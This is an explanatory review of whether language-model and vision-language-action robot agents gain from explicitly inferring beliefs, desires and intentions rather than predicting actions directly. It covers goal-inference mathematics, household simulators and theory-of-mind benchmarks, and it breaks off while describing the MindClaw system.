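# Explicit Belief-Desire-Intention Reasoning in Language-Model Agents Compared with Direct Action Prediction

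## Background: agents that plan with language models, and the belief-desire-intention model

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated character that perceives a space and acts in it. Since about 2022, researchers have run such agents with language models and with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text. The simplest method is direct action prediction, in which the model receives what the agent sees and hears, plus any instruction, and outputs the next action without writing out any steps in between. Alternatively, the model can first write down what the agent and the people around it believe and want, and what the agent intends to do, and then choose an action. These three categories come from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which philosophers and computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s to explain how agents plan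 and to build planning agents.

Suppose a man goes to a cupboard for his mug, but someone moved it to the dishwasher while he was out. A household robot that has learned which actions tend to follow which scenes might open the cupboard for him. A robot that infers that he wants the mug and wrongly believes it is in the cupboard has a reason to go to the dishwasher. In experiments, explicitly inferring beliefs and desires sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes does harm.

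### Planners that output symbols, models that output motion

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration that a language model could plan for an embodied agent. They prompted GPT-3 and Codex, two OpenAI models, with one worked example of a household task and the name of a new one, such as "make breakfast". Without extra training, the models wrote steps like "open fridge", "grab milk" and "close fridge". The plans read well, but only 18% would run in a simulated house. Some failed because they used words the simulator did not support, and others because they skipped an obvious step, such as opening the fridge before reaching into it.

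The repair was a kind of translation. The simulator accepts a fixed list of actions, so Huang and colleagues scored every permitted action $a$ against the phrases $\hat{a}$ that the model proposed for the next step, and took the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{\hat{a}} \left[ C(f(\hat{a}), f(a)) + \beta \, P(\hat{a}) \right]$$

Here $f$ is a second language model that turns a phrase into a vector, $C$ measures how similar two vectors are, $P(\hat{a})$ reflects how probable the phrase was under the planning model, and $\beta$ is a weight. They then put the chosen action back into the prompt before asking for the next step, so that later steps built on things the agent could really do. The full procedure, which also picked a worked example close to the task at hand, raised the share of runnable plans to 79%. Human raters, however, judged the resulting plans somewhat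 less correct. (The two measures can come apart completely. A program that makes the agent wander around the house runs without a hitch and accomplishes nothing.)

VLM planners have kept this basic form. In an example from *Dream-VL & Dream-VLA* (2025), the model receives a picture and the instruction to place a hardback on a shelf, and it outputs two commands, `navigate-to` with the shelf as its argument and `place-on` with the book. These commands are symbols that don't specify how far to extend the arm or how hard to grip, so another program has to supply the movement.

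On many robots that other program is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$. The observation $o_t$ bundles the camera images, the instruction and the robot's sense of its own joints, and $A_t$ is a short run of upcoming motor commands. Some designs split the job between a planner and a controller:

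$$\text{images so far} + \text{instruction} \;\xrightarrow{\text{planner}}\; z_t$$

$$z_t + \text{current image} + \text{joint state} \;\xrightarrow{\text{controller}}\; A_t$$

The planner outputs an intermediate result, $z_t$, which the controller turns into movement. In existing robots, $z_t$ is typically a subtask in words, a path through the image or a picture of the goal. In explicit BDI reasoning, $z_t$ includes statements about what someone believes, wants and intends.

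Most VLAs have no such intermediate step. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) attributes poor performance on long tasks, where early mistakes compound, to this absence. Its model first predicts a rough trajectory, in the same vocabulary as its motor commands, and then fills in the detail. This method outperformed direct action generation in simulators and on a physical robot, most clearly on tasks with several stages. Kadam and Parsa describe embodied chain-of-thought, which trains a VLA to write out plans, subtasks and object locations before it moves. They report that it raised the success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, by 28 percentage points with no additional robot data. Neither method uses descriptions of anyone's mental states, so when a BDI system outperforms direct prediction, some of the gain may come simply from having an intermediate plan.

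Google's current robotics products use separate models for planning and movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a model that talks with people, plans tasks of several steps and leaves the movement to whichever VLA the robot uses. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA, which handles movement.

The distinction is becoming less clear, though. In *MotorMind* (2026), a general VLM chooses commands such as moving left by a stated distance or opening the gripper, and a conventional controller works out the joint motion. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) goes further and has a general-purpose model control a four-legged robot that steps on a pedal bin to throw away soda cans, after practice in a physics simulator.

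### Household simulators

Much of the evidence about explicit reasoning comes from simulated homes, and what a simulator can execute limits what an experiment there can establish.

VirtualHome, the environment that Huang and colleagues used, represents an activity as a program in which each line applies one of 42 basic actions to a named object. In the program for relaxing on the sofa, the character walks to the living room and then to the television, finds the sofa, sits down, turns towards the television and watches it. ThreeDWorld simulates physics in more detail, so objects fall, collide and make sounds, and its agents can go to an object, reach for it, grasp it and drop it. Habitat began as a simulator for navigating three-dimensional scans of real buildings, with actions such as moving forward a short distance or turning by a few degrees. Later versions added moveable objects, drawers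 that open and human figures that share the space with a robot.

In a simulator with commands as coarse as VirtualHome's, "grab milk" works if the fridge is open and the milk is there. A robot can fail even under those conditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup, perhaps because the position estimate was stale or the motion came too late. A success rate in VirtualHome therefore mainly measures whether the agent chose the right actions. This is arguably an advantage for studying goals and beliefs, since dropped cups would only add noise, but the success rate doesn't carry over to a physical kitchen.

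### Ways of getting a model to reason or act

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. It changes the input and leaves the model's weights alone.

The other methods change the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so that it produces similar outputs on new inputs. Behaviour cloning applies the same method to demonstrations, where the input is what a demonstrator perceived and the output is what the demonstrator did. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The choice of reward matters a good deal for BDI systems, because a designer can reward the final action, the stated beliefs and goals, or both.

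An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed, which the full system's score alone cannot show. Kadam and Parsa describe one for the vision-language-action model π0.5. Training data from other robots and environments mattered for its performance in homes it had never seen, but web data made no statistically significant difference to overall task success.

### Where belief, desire and intention come from

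A common philosophical account explains action by desires and beliefs. For example, Anna walks to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some in it. On this view, an intention is just the right combination of desires and beliefs. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued against this view in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He held that people are planners who settle questions in advance so that their later actions fit together. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing they can't do both, but intending both would be irrational because the two intentions could not be part of one workable plan.

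Bratman (1987) developed the idea into a book-length theory in which intentions are parts of plans, usually incomplete ones that the agent fills in later. In this theory, commitment distinguishes an intention from even a very strong desire. An intention controls conduct, the agent tends to keep it without reconsidering, and it leads the agent to think about how to achieve it. Not all philosophers accept this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists some who still reduce intention to desire plus beliefs about means, and others who think the special demand for consistency is a myth.

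AI researchers took up the theory for a practical reason that does not depend on how that argument is resolved. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed. Plans reduce the deliberation needed. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there, can ignore options that would make her miss it, and can arrange the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Their proposed architecture has a filter that takes little computation and discards options incompatible with the agent's current plans. An override lets the agent consider such options when a problem or opportunity is serious enough. If the override triggers too easily, the agent reconsiders everything and the filter saves no work, but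 if it hardly ever triggers, the agent continues with a plan that no longer works.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, formalized this in logic and then implemented it in software. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention the same standing as belief and desire in a formal system. In one of their examples, a patient who believes that a filling always causes pain can intend to have her tooth filled without intending the pain. An agent therefore need not intend everything it expects its actions to cause.

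Four years later, Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, made the engineering case with an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, that works out the order in which aircraft should land. The system needs beliefs because no single reading gives it the whole state of the wind and the traffic. It needs desires, meaning objectives such as landing a given flight at a given time, and these may conflict. With those two alone it faces a bad choice whenever the wind shifts. It can recompute the best action at every step, as decision theory recommends, and risk being overtaken by events while it computes. Or it can run its chosen procedure to the end, as ordinary programs do, and risk executing a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the chosen course of action as a third component, the intention, lets the designer limit how often the system reopens the decision. (A BDI program is,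 in outline, a loop that keeps these three stores up to date and acts on them.)

Language models fit this picture awkwardly because their knowledge is spread through their weights, whereas programmers gave the older agents explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that telling a language model a new fact does not permanently revise what it "believes". A fact in the prompt lasts only as long as the session. In practice, an explicit belief in a language-model agent is usually a line of text in its context, or an entry in a separate record that other software maintains. Intentions usually take the same form, but if the model writes a new one at every step and nothing holds it to the previous one, the commitment that Bratman had in mind is missing.

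Some researchers want agents to have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions for reasons other than performance. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) worry that builders of agents increasingly treat these concepts as unnecessary, to the detriment of sound software engineering. That argument could be right even if BDI reasoning never raised an agent's success rate, so it should be kept separate from the claim that such reasoning makes agents plan better.

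### Other people's minds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or guide action. Psychologists commonly test for it with a false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but most children under about four say the box. Because Sally's belief is false, a child who merely reports where the marble is gets it wrong. In a harder version, the child has to say what Anne thinks Sally believes, which is a second-order belief.

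Bratman and Rao and Georgeff were concerned with how an agent organises its own deliberation. Theory of mind uses the same vocabulary to describe somebody else. Papers on embodied agents often run these together, and the man looking for his mug shows how different the contents can be:

| | The robot's own state | The robot's account of the man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | The mug is in the dishwasher | He thinks the mug is in the cupboard |
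| Desire | To help him | He wants his mug |
| Intention | To fetch the mug from the dishwasher | He is about to search the cupboard |

A robot can get one column right and the other wrong. It might understand exactly what the man knows and wants but have no workable plan for getting the mug out of the dishwasher, or it might plan well for a goal he doesn't have. Researchers can check the left column by watching whether the robot's plan succeeds, but to check the right column they need an independent record of what the man knew and wanted. MindPower, a recent framework that runs from perception through mental states to action, puts both columns in a single chain. When such a system outperforms direct action prediction, the improvement could come from better planning or from better understanding of the person, and researchers need ablations that remove one column at a time to find out which.

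## How inferring a goal differs from predicting an action

A robot that predicts actions directly learns a single conditional probability. Let $h$ stand for everything it has observed so far, including what the people nearby have done, $u$ for the instruction, and $a$ for the robot's next action. Behaviour cloning fits

$$P(a \mid h, u)$$

to recorded examples, and the robot takes an action that this distribution makes likely. Nothing in the formula stands for what anyone wants.

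Goal inference introduces another variable, the person's goal $g$, and splits the job in two. One component estimates $P(g \mid h, u)$, which is how probable each goal is given the history and the instruction. The other is a policy, $P(a \mid h, u, g)$, which picks an action for a given goal. Summing over the goals gives back the direct predictor:

$$P(a \mid h, u) = \sum_g P(g \mid h, u)\, P(a \mid h, u, g)$$

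Anyone who knows how likely each goal is, and how likely each action is given each goal, can compute what an ideal direct predictor would output. In general, nobody can infer the goal from the action probabilities alone. For example, if packing books and tidying a room both call for a robot to fetch a book, it fetches the book however likely each goal is.

A network can learn $P(g \mid h, u)$ from labelled examples. The alternative is inverse planning, which asks which goal would best explain what the person did, if the person acts roughly rationally. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system of this kind, called CLIPS, to help people who give ambiguous instructions. In simplified form it computes

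$$P(g \mid h, u) \propto P(g)\; P(u \mid h, g) \prod_t P(a^{\text{person}}_t \mid s_t, g)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$. A planner supplies the last factor. For each candidate goal it estimates how costly the person's possible moves would be, and the model assumes that people choose cheaper moves exponentially more often. A language model supplies the middle factor by scoring how likely the person would be to use those words, given a plan.

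### The book and the coat

Suppose a woman has put three books into a box, one after another. She then says to a robot, "pass that from the sofa", and on the sofa lie a book and a coat. (Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, use almost the same request to motivate a system that infers the person's goal before it plans.)

She might be packing books or tidying everything away, and before she starts, each goal has a probability of 0.5. If she is packing books, each thing she picks up is a book with probability 0.9. If she is tidying, the probability is 0.5. After three books,

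$$P(\text{packing} \mid \text{3 books}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.5^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.854} \approx 0.85$$

Assume that she would be equally likely to make this request under either goal, so that her words leave the 0.85 where it is. If she is packing, she wants the book. If she is tidying, the book and the coat are equally likely. The probability that "book" is the right answer is therefore

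$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.5 \approx 0.93$$

A robot that had not watched her would put it at 0.75.

Suppose a direct predictor has trained on a very large number of such episodes, and the book was the right object in about 93% of those where someone boxed three books and then made this request. The predictor learns to output "book" with probability 0.93 without needing a variable for whether the person is packing or tidying, so the explicit step adds no information.

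In general, a system computes its estimate of the goal from $h$ and $u$, so the estimate can't contain any information about the right action that $h$ and $u$ lack. This result is called the data processing inequality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines the same puzzle in language-model training. Developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model against it, although the extra stage can only lose information. The paper proves that under idealised assumptions, including exact optimisation, this two-stage method and training directly on the preferences produce the same model. In practice, the two-stage method usually works better. The paper finds most support for the explanation that, on many problems, learning to recognise a good answer is easier than learning to produce one, so the first stage narrows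 the search in the second. By analogy, inferring a goal can't help a perfect predictor, but it might help a system with limited data and imperfect training if goals are simpler to learn than actions.

### A robot that learns from its own guesses

The equality may not hold once the robot acts more than once. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) confirms that, for a single choice, sampling a hidden task and then acting on it gives the same action probabilities as summing over the tasks. Its counterexample for longer interactions has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model trains on recordings of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the opened box always held the prize in the recordings.

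The same thing can happen at the sofa, where a robot that samples from its own predictions will fetch the coat about 7% of the time. If it then treats that choice as if it came from an expert who knew the woman's goal, it becomes certain that she is tidying, because packing books never calls for a coat. Fetching the book causes a smaller error, raising the robot's probability that she is packing from 0.85 to 0.92 without any new evidence.

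The correction is for the robot to infer the goal from the person's actions and from the consequences of its own actions, but not from its own choice of actions. CLIPS does this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant without the correction might notice that it has been standing still and infer that the person's goal needs no help. They add that earlier systems with explicit goal inference made this mistake, so representing the goal explicitly doesn't prevent it. An explicit goal does make the mistake easy to fix, because the designer only has to delete a term from a formula. Ortega and colleagues show that suitable training can teach a direct predictor the same distinction, so the easy fix is a weak argument for explicit goals.

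### Four things a stated goal could still add

One candidate is the extra supervision that goal labels provide. If a training example is labelled only with the action, fetching the book, the learner must work out why the three earlier books mattered. A goal label supplies that link. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved how much such labels can help in an idealised setting. The learner must reproduce an unknown rule that generates a chain of $T$ symbols, the last of which is the answer. If the training examples show the whole chain, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$, provided the rule comes from a family of limited complexity. If they show only the answer, the number can grow in proportion to $T$, although for some families of rules it barely grows. In simulations in *CoT Information* (2025), showing the chain cut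 the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

These savings are large, but they may be much smaller for a household robot. The labels in the theory are always correct, because they come from the same process that produced the answer. An experimenter can record the goal assigned to a simulated character, but in a real home an annotator has to guess what the person wanted, often from the same video that the robot will learn from. The potential saving also grows with the length of the chain, and a goal followed by an action is a short chain. Finally, Hanneke and colleagues judge the trained system only on its final answer. Their theorem supports training on goal labels, which a designer could do without having the finished robot state a goal.

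Writing out a goal also gives the model more computation, because a language model runs its network again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested whether length alone improves answers. The study sampled 25 language models many times on the same mathematics questions and paired shorter solutions with solutions at least 50% longer that followed the same plan. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, the longer solutions were no more accurate for the 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek distillation family. The DeepSeek distillations gained about two percentage points, and the extra text in their successful solutions tended to contain checks of earlier work. In a separate test with the numbers blanked out, wordier reasoning improved results, but filler of the same length produced none of that gain.

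Other results suggest that extra computation alone can help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 300 filler tokens of counting, unrelated to the question, raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts. But filler has theoretical limits. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that filler lets a model do more work in parallel, whereas written steps let it build each result on the last, which is strictly more powerful.

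If a robot's language model writes "she is packing books" before the robot acts, it differs from a direct predictor in both what it has written and how much it has computed, which confounds comparisons between them. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a control that writes the same amount of irrelevant text.

An inferred goal can also be reused in new situations. "All the books in the box" applies just as well to a book the robot has never seen, and a planner that can recognise the book can work out how to put it in the box, whereas a direct predictor has to generalise from the actions in its training data. This advantage is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) write in *NOPA* that inverse planning often outperforms a trained goal predictor in unfamiliar scenarios, because it can infer what rational behaviour would look like there.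 Both methods output a goal, though, so the comparison doesn't test whether having a goal is better than having none.

A test on a physical arm shows that a robot can get better with unfamiliar objects without one. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA to put coloured blocks in a box and then tested it on red, a colour missing from the demonstrations. The ordinary model succeeded in 2 of 30 trials. With a training method that makes the model rely more on the instruction, and adds no written goal, it succeeded in 9. (A different VLA, π0.5, managed 7 without the method, so the choice of base model may matter nearly as much.)

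The best-supported advantage of stating a goal is that people and software can check it. Someone debugging the robot can see whether it misread the person's goal or made a mistake while fetching. Wan and colleagues separate these errors by reporting the accuracy of the inferred task alongside the success rate. NOPA, Puig and colleagues' household helper, checks goals automatically. It samples 20 candidate goals, predicts how the person would pursue each, and discards a candidate as soon as the person does something outside the predicted plan. In one simulated episode, the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped the goals that involved nearby food. Removing this check significantly reduced how much time the helper saved.

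Such a check is useful only if the stated goal determines the action. In NOPA it does, because the planner takes the goal as its input. When a language model writes a goal and then an action, the goal may not determine the action, because the action can also depend on the rest of the model's input.

### How committing to one goal can hurt

Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to a man wanting toast, 0.3 to tea, and 0.3 to instant noodles. It has time to do one thing before he arrives. Toast needs bread, while tea and noodles both need the kettle.

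| How the robot decides | What it does | Chance of helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on the single likeliest goal | Fetches the bread | 40% |
| Samples a goal, then acts on it | Fetches the bread 40% of the time, fills the kettle 60% of the time | 52% |
| Weighs every goal | Fills the kettle | 60% |

An ideal direct predictor would give the kettle a probability of 0.6 and fill it. The robot that names the most likely goal does worse, even though its beliefs about the man are exactly right. It ignores the other goals, which together have 60% of the probability, before choosing what to do.

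In the book-and-coat example the likeliest goal also recommended the best action, so the mistake would have done no harm. When it would do harm, the designer can keep the explicit step and pass the whole distribution over goals to the planner. CLIPS does this, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it considers. In one of its puzzles, a person who wants one of several gems asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two. CLIPS favours the door that leads to both the blue gem and the green one, as human participants did.

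Across 30 such puzzles, CLIPS gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74, yet 97% of the help it chose was right. Across 25 household problems in VirtualHome, the figures were 0.63 and 87%. Choosing a helpful action is often easier than identifying the goal, so a system that must settle on one goal first takes on a harder problem than it needs to.

In the simulated apartments used by Puig and colleagues, a helper that acts on a wrong guess can undo work the person has already finished. Their helper, NOPA, therefore scores each possible contribution roughly by the chance that it is needed, multiplied by the time it would save, minus the effort and disturbance involved. If it is unsure which table the plates belong on, it can hand them to the person. In 100 test episodes, NOPA saved more time than a helper that always planned for the most likely goal. The gap was wider when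 the network that proposed goals had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000 and was less accurate. The two helpers also inferred goals differently, so the difference in planning may not explain the whole gap. But the result is consistent with the kitchen example, where planning for a single guess works less well as the probabilities spread out.

### Training a robot model without the instruction

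So far the direct predictor has been an ideal one that uses everything in $h$ and $u$. Lian and colleagues tested how much a real VLA needs $u$. They trained one on images alone and compared its success rates with those of the same kind of model trained with instructions.

| Benchmark | With the instruction | Trained without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
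| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

On RoboCasa, the image-only model, which received no instructions, scored three points below the normal model's 47.8% overall. It did better than the normal model on 10 of the 24 tasks, including putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%), and far worse on others, such as moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). With 50 trials per task, chance could plausibly account for the overall gap. The normal model's score is also a published figure, not the result of a new run alongside the image-only model.

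The explanation is that in these tasks the picture gives the instruction away. If every training scene with a can and an open drawer comes with the instruction to put the can in the drawer and close it, the words are redundant. *APT* (2026) proves a general version of this. Write $v$ for the image and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the image leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, then

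$$0 \le H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, u) \le H(u \mid v) \le \epsilon$$

Knowing the instruction can reduce the uncertainty about the action by at most $\epsilon$. The best model that ignores instructions therefore has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best model that uses them, so training does very little to make the model use instructions.

LIBERO Goal is different because several tasks share the same scene. The bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove, and the image doesn't show which. The image-only model succeeded in only 9.8% of trials there, about what it would score by doing one of the suite's ten tasks regardless of the request. SimplerEnv shows that this problem can be hard to detect during training. The image-only model reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the normal model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, which overstates their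 similarity, but the gap gives little hint that the normal model would succeed in more than half of the test trials and the image-only model in almost none.

A high success rate on a benchmark like RoboCasa is therefore poor evidence that a VLA follows instructions, and even poorer evidence that it has inferred what someone wants. But these experiments removed the instructions before training, so they show that a model can succeed without instructions. They don't show whether a model trained with instructions ignores them.

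Other researchers have tested that directly, with mixed results, and robot models evidently do not all ignore language. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to two VLAs that had been trained with instructions, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both reacted strongly to a blank instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, as one would expect if they were partly relying on the picture. The study measured error in the predicted movements, not how often a robot would have failed. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that models with visual shortcuts succeed in familiar scenes and fail when the visual cue and the instruction point to different tasks. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) documents the opposite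 failure, in which shortcuts from the instruction override what the robot sees.

The masking tests also don't show that a robot needs an explicit goal. The instructions in these benchmarks name the task, so there is no hidden desire to infer. The claim behind MindPower that VLAs are confined to action commands is about the models' output, which Lian and colleagues did not change in either their tests or their remedy. In the remedy, the model processes each training example once with only the image and once with both the image and the instruction, and an added loss term rewards internal action representations that help predict the instruction. This raised the score from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, without the trained model generating any text before it acts.

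A goal-inference model trained on the same data could have the same problem. If the scene is enough to predict the instruction, it is usually enough to predict the goal label too, so the model can learn to infer a goal from the scene without using what the person said or did. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where the same objects go with different requests. For the robot at the sofa, that would mean many recordings with both a book and a coat in view, in which people sometimes wanted the book and sometimes the coat.

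## Belief: keeping what is true apart from what each person thinks is true

Inverse planning, in the form given above, judges each of a person's moves against $s_t$, the actual state of the world. That goes wrong when the person is mistaken. Suppose the man from the first example walks to the cupboard, and a robot has to work out whether he wants his mug or a plate. The plates are in the cupboard. The mug is in the dishwasher, but he doesn't know that. A robot that assumes he knows where everything is will conclude that he wants a plate, because the cupboard would be a strange place to go for the mug. If the robot judges his walk against what he believes, it fits both goals equally well. The formula needs one change, from $s_t$ to the person's belief $b_t$:

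$$P(g \mid h, u) \propto P(g)\; P(u \mid h, g) \prod_t P(a^{\text{person}}_t \mid b_t, g)$$

To fetch the mug, though, the robot has to go to the dishwasher, so it can't discard $s_t$. It needs one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. Here is how the two would change if the man's daughter moved the mug:

| Event | Where the mug is | Where he thinks it is | Where she thinks it is |
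| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He puts the mug in the cupboard while she watches | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| He leaves, and she moves it to the dishwasher | Dishwasher | Cupboard | Dishwasher |
| He comes back | Dishwasher | Cupboard | Dishwasher |
| He opens the cupboard | Dishwasher | Not in the cupboard | Dishwasher |
| She tells him where it is | Dishwasher | Dishwasher | Dishwasher |

Moving the mug always changes the first of the three location columns. It changes a person's column only if that person saw the move, or later saw the result or heard about it. Coming back into the kitchen changes nothing, because the dishwasher door is shut. Opening the cupboard tells the man where the mug isn't, so a table that stores one location per object also needs a way to record "unknown". (For the robot, the last two columns are second-order beliefs.)

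The robot's record of where things are is only an estimate. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes RoVLaP, a planner for a simulated household robot that stores this estimate as probabilities. If a bowl might be hidden in a cabinet, RoVLaP opens the cabinet first, and its plan works whether or not the bowl is there. A system that must choose one interpretation of each image can conclude that the robot is already holding a book that is only near its gripper.

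### Working out what someone has seen

To fill in the man's column, a robot has to know what he saw, even when it wasn't watching him. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) used geometry to estimate this. Their robot starts with a map of the house, which it assumes the person also knows, and updates its own copy from its camera as it moves around. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, and uses a route-finding algorithm to guess how they got there from where it last saw them. It then draws lines from each point on that route to the objects in the person's likely field of view. If no wall blocks a line, the robot copies its own entry for that object into the person's record.

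Kolb and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome, in a scenario called "Parents are Out!". A simulated person leaves a tidy house, comes back to find most of the objects moved, and walks through the rooms with the robot following. The robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by 0.36 metres on average. Some of that error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved.

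This result is promising, but the test conditions were favourable. The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method that the robot assumed, whereas real people can look straight at things and fail to notice them. Reconstructing the person's route also gave no benefit in the ablations, perhaps because a robot that follows someone closely has few gaps to fill. The error without that step was 0.345 metres. Kolb and colleagues ran the same software on a physical Stretch robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

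Experiments on perspective-taking give some reason for caution about the simpler approach of showing a VLM the scene and asking what the person can see. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 VLMs two sets of questions. IntentBench has 100 questions about what people in ambiguous social scenes intend, and PerspectBench has 241 about how a group of drink cans looks to a doll placed at another angle. Every model beat chance on intentions, and the best came close to human accuracy, but none beat chance on the doll's viewpoint. Larger models were better at recognising intentions but no better at taking the doll's view.

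The paper acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. Pictures of social scenes are probably more common in training data than pictures of cans arranged around a doll, so the gap may partly reflect familiarity. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by asking different questions about the same images. In its test, FlipSet, a toy monkey sits across from the camera with a card between them, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the right answer is "18". Across 103 models, average accuracy was 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 76% of all answers repeated the camera's view. In a follow-up, 24 models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but worked out what it saw only 10% of the time.

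The marked answers are a little odd because Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. From there the characters would be hidden or mirrored, and "18" is what someone would see across a card lying flat. Some errors may therefore reflect an unclear task. A separate test, *Beyond Recognition* (2025), also found that models can detect orientation correctly and still fail to take the corresponding viewpoint.

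These results matter less for belief tables than they might seem to. Psychologists distinguish between knowing whether someone can see an object and knowing how it looks to them, and a belief table mostly needs the first. To track where the man thinks the mug is, the robot has to know whether he could see his daughter move it, not how the mug looked from where he stood. PerspectBench and FlipSet test the second, which would matter if he asked for "the cup on the left". The models tested are also fairly old, and those in PerspectBench date from 2024 or earlier. Still, a robot that already has a map can calculate lines of sight, so there is little reason to have a VLM guess them.

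### The MindHelper Challenge

An agent that knows someone is mistaken must still decide whether to tell them. Kolb and colleagues had a language model choose which of a person's false beliefs were relevant to an activity such as cooking. When the model considered one object at a time and wrote out its reasoning, 77% of its alerts were relevant, but it found only 41% of the objects worth mentioning. When it was given the whole list at once, it found 86% of them, but only 56% of its alerts were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method, which gives fewer alerts, because they expect people to mind an irrelevant alert more than a missing one.

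*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark centred on this decision. The MindHelper Challenge uses MindPower's two tasks, correcting false beliefs and completing unstated goals, but replaces the finished videos with live simulations in VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld. At each step the robot sees what is happening and outputs either an action or "none". Its actions change the scene, and it must then respond to the changed scene. In one episode, David has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing until this belief stops him from finding the apple, and then fetch it from the refrigerator.

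The main measures are:

- **Task accuracy:** the percentage of episodes in which the robot completes the task, judged by people watching the recordings.
- **Precise intervention rate (PIR):** of the episodes where someone needs help, the percentage in which the robot steps in during the right period.
- **Precise silence rate (PSR):** of the episodes where nobody needs help, the percentage in which the robot does nothing throughout.
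- **Precision intervention accuracy (PIA):** the average of PIR and PSR.

A robot that never acts gets a PSR of 100% and a PIA of 50%, so a PIA slightly above 50% is a weak result. Two other measures compare the robot's actions with a reference sequence. One of them, called "success rate", measures how much the two sequences overlap, not whether the robot succeeded.

### How MindClaw decides what to do

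Zhang and colleagues also built a system for the challenge, called MindClaw. Its belief table has two parts, which correspond to the two records above:

$$\texttt{visual\_facts}[\text{object}] \rightarrow \text{location}$$

$$\texttt{actor\_beliefs}[\text{person}][\text{object}] \rightarrow \text{location}$$

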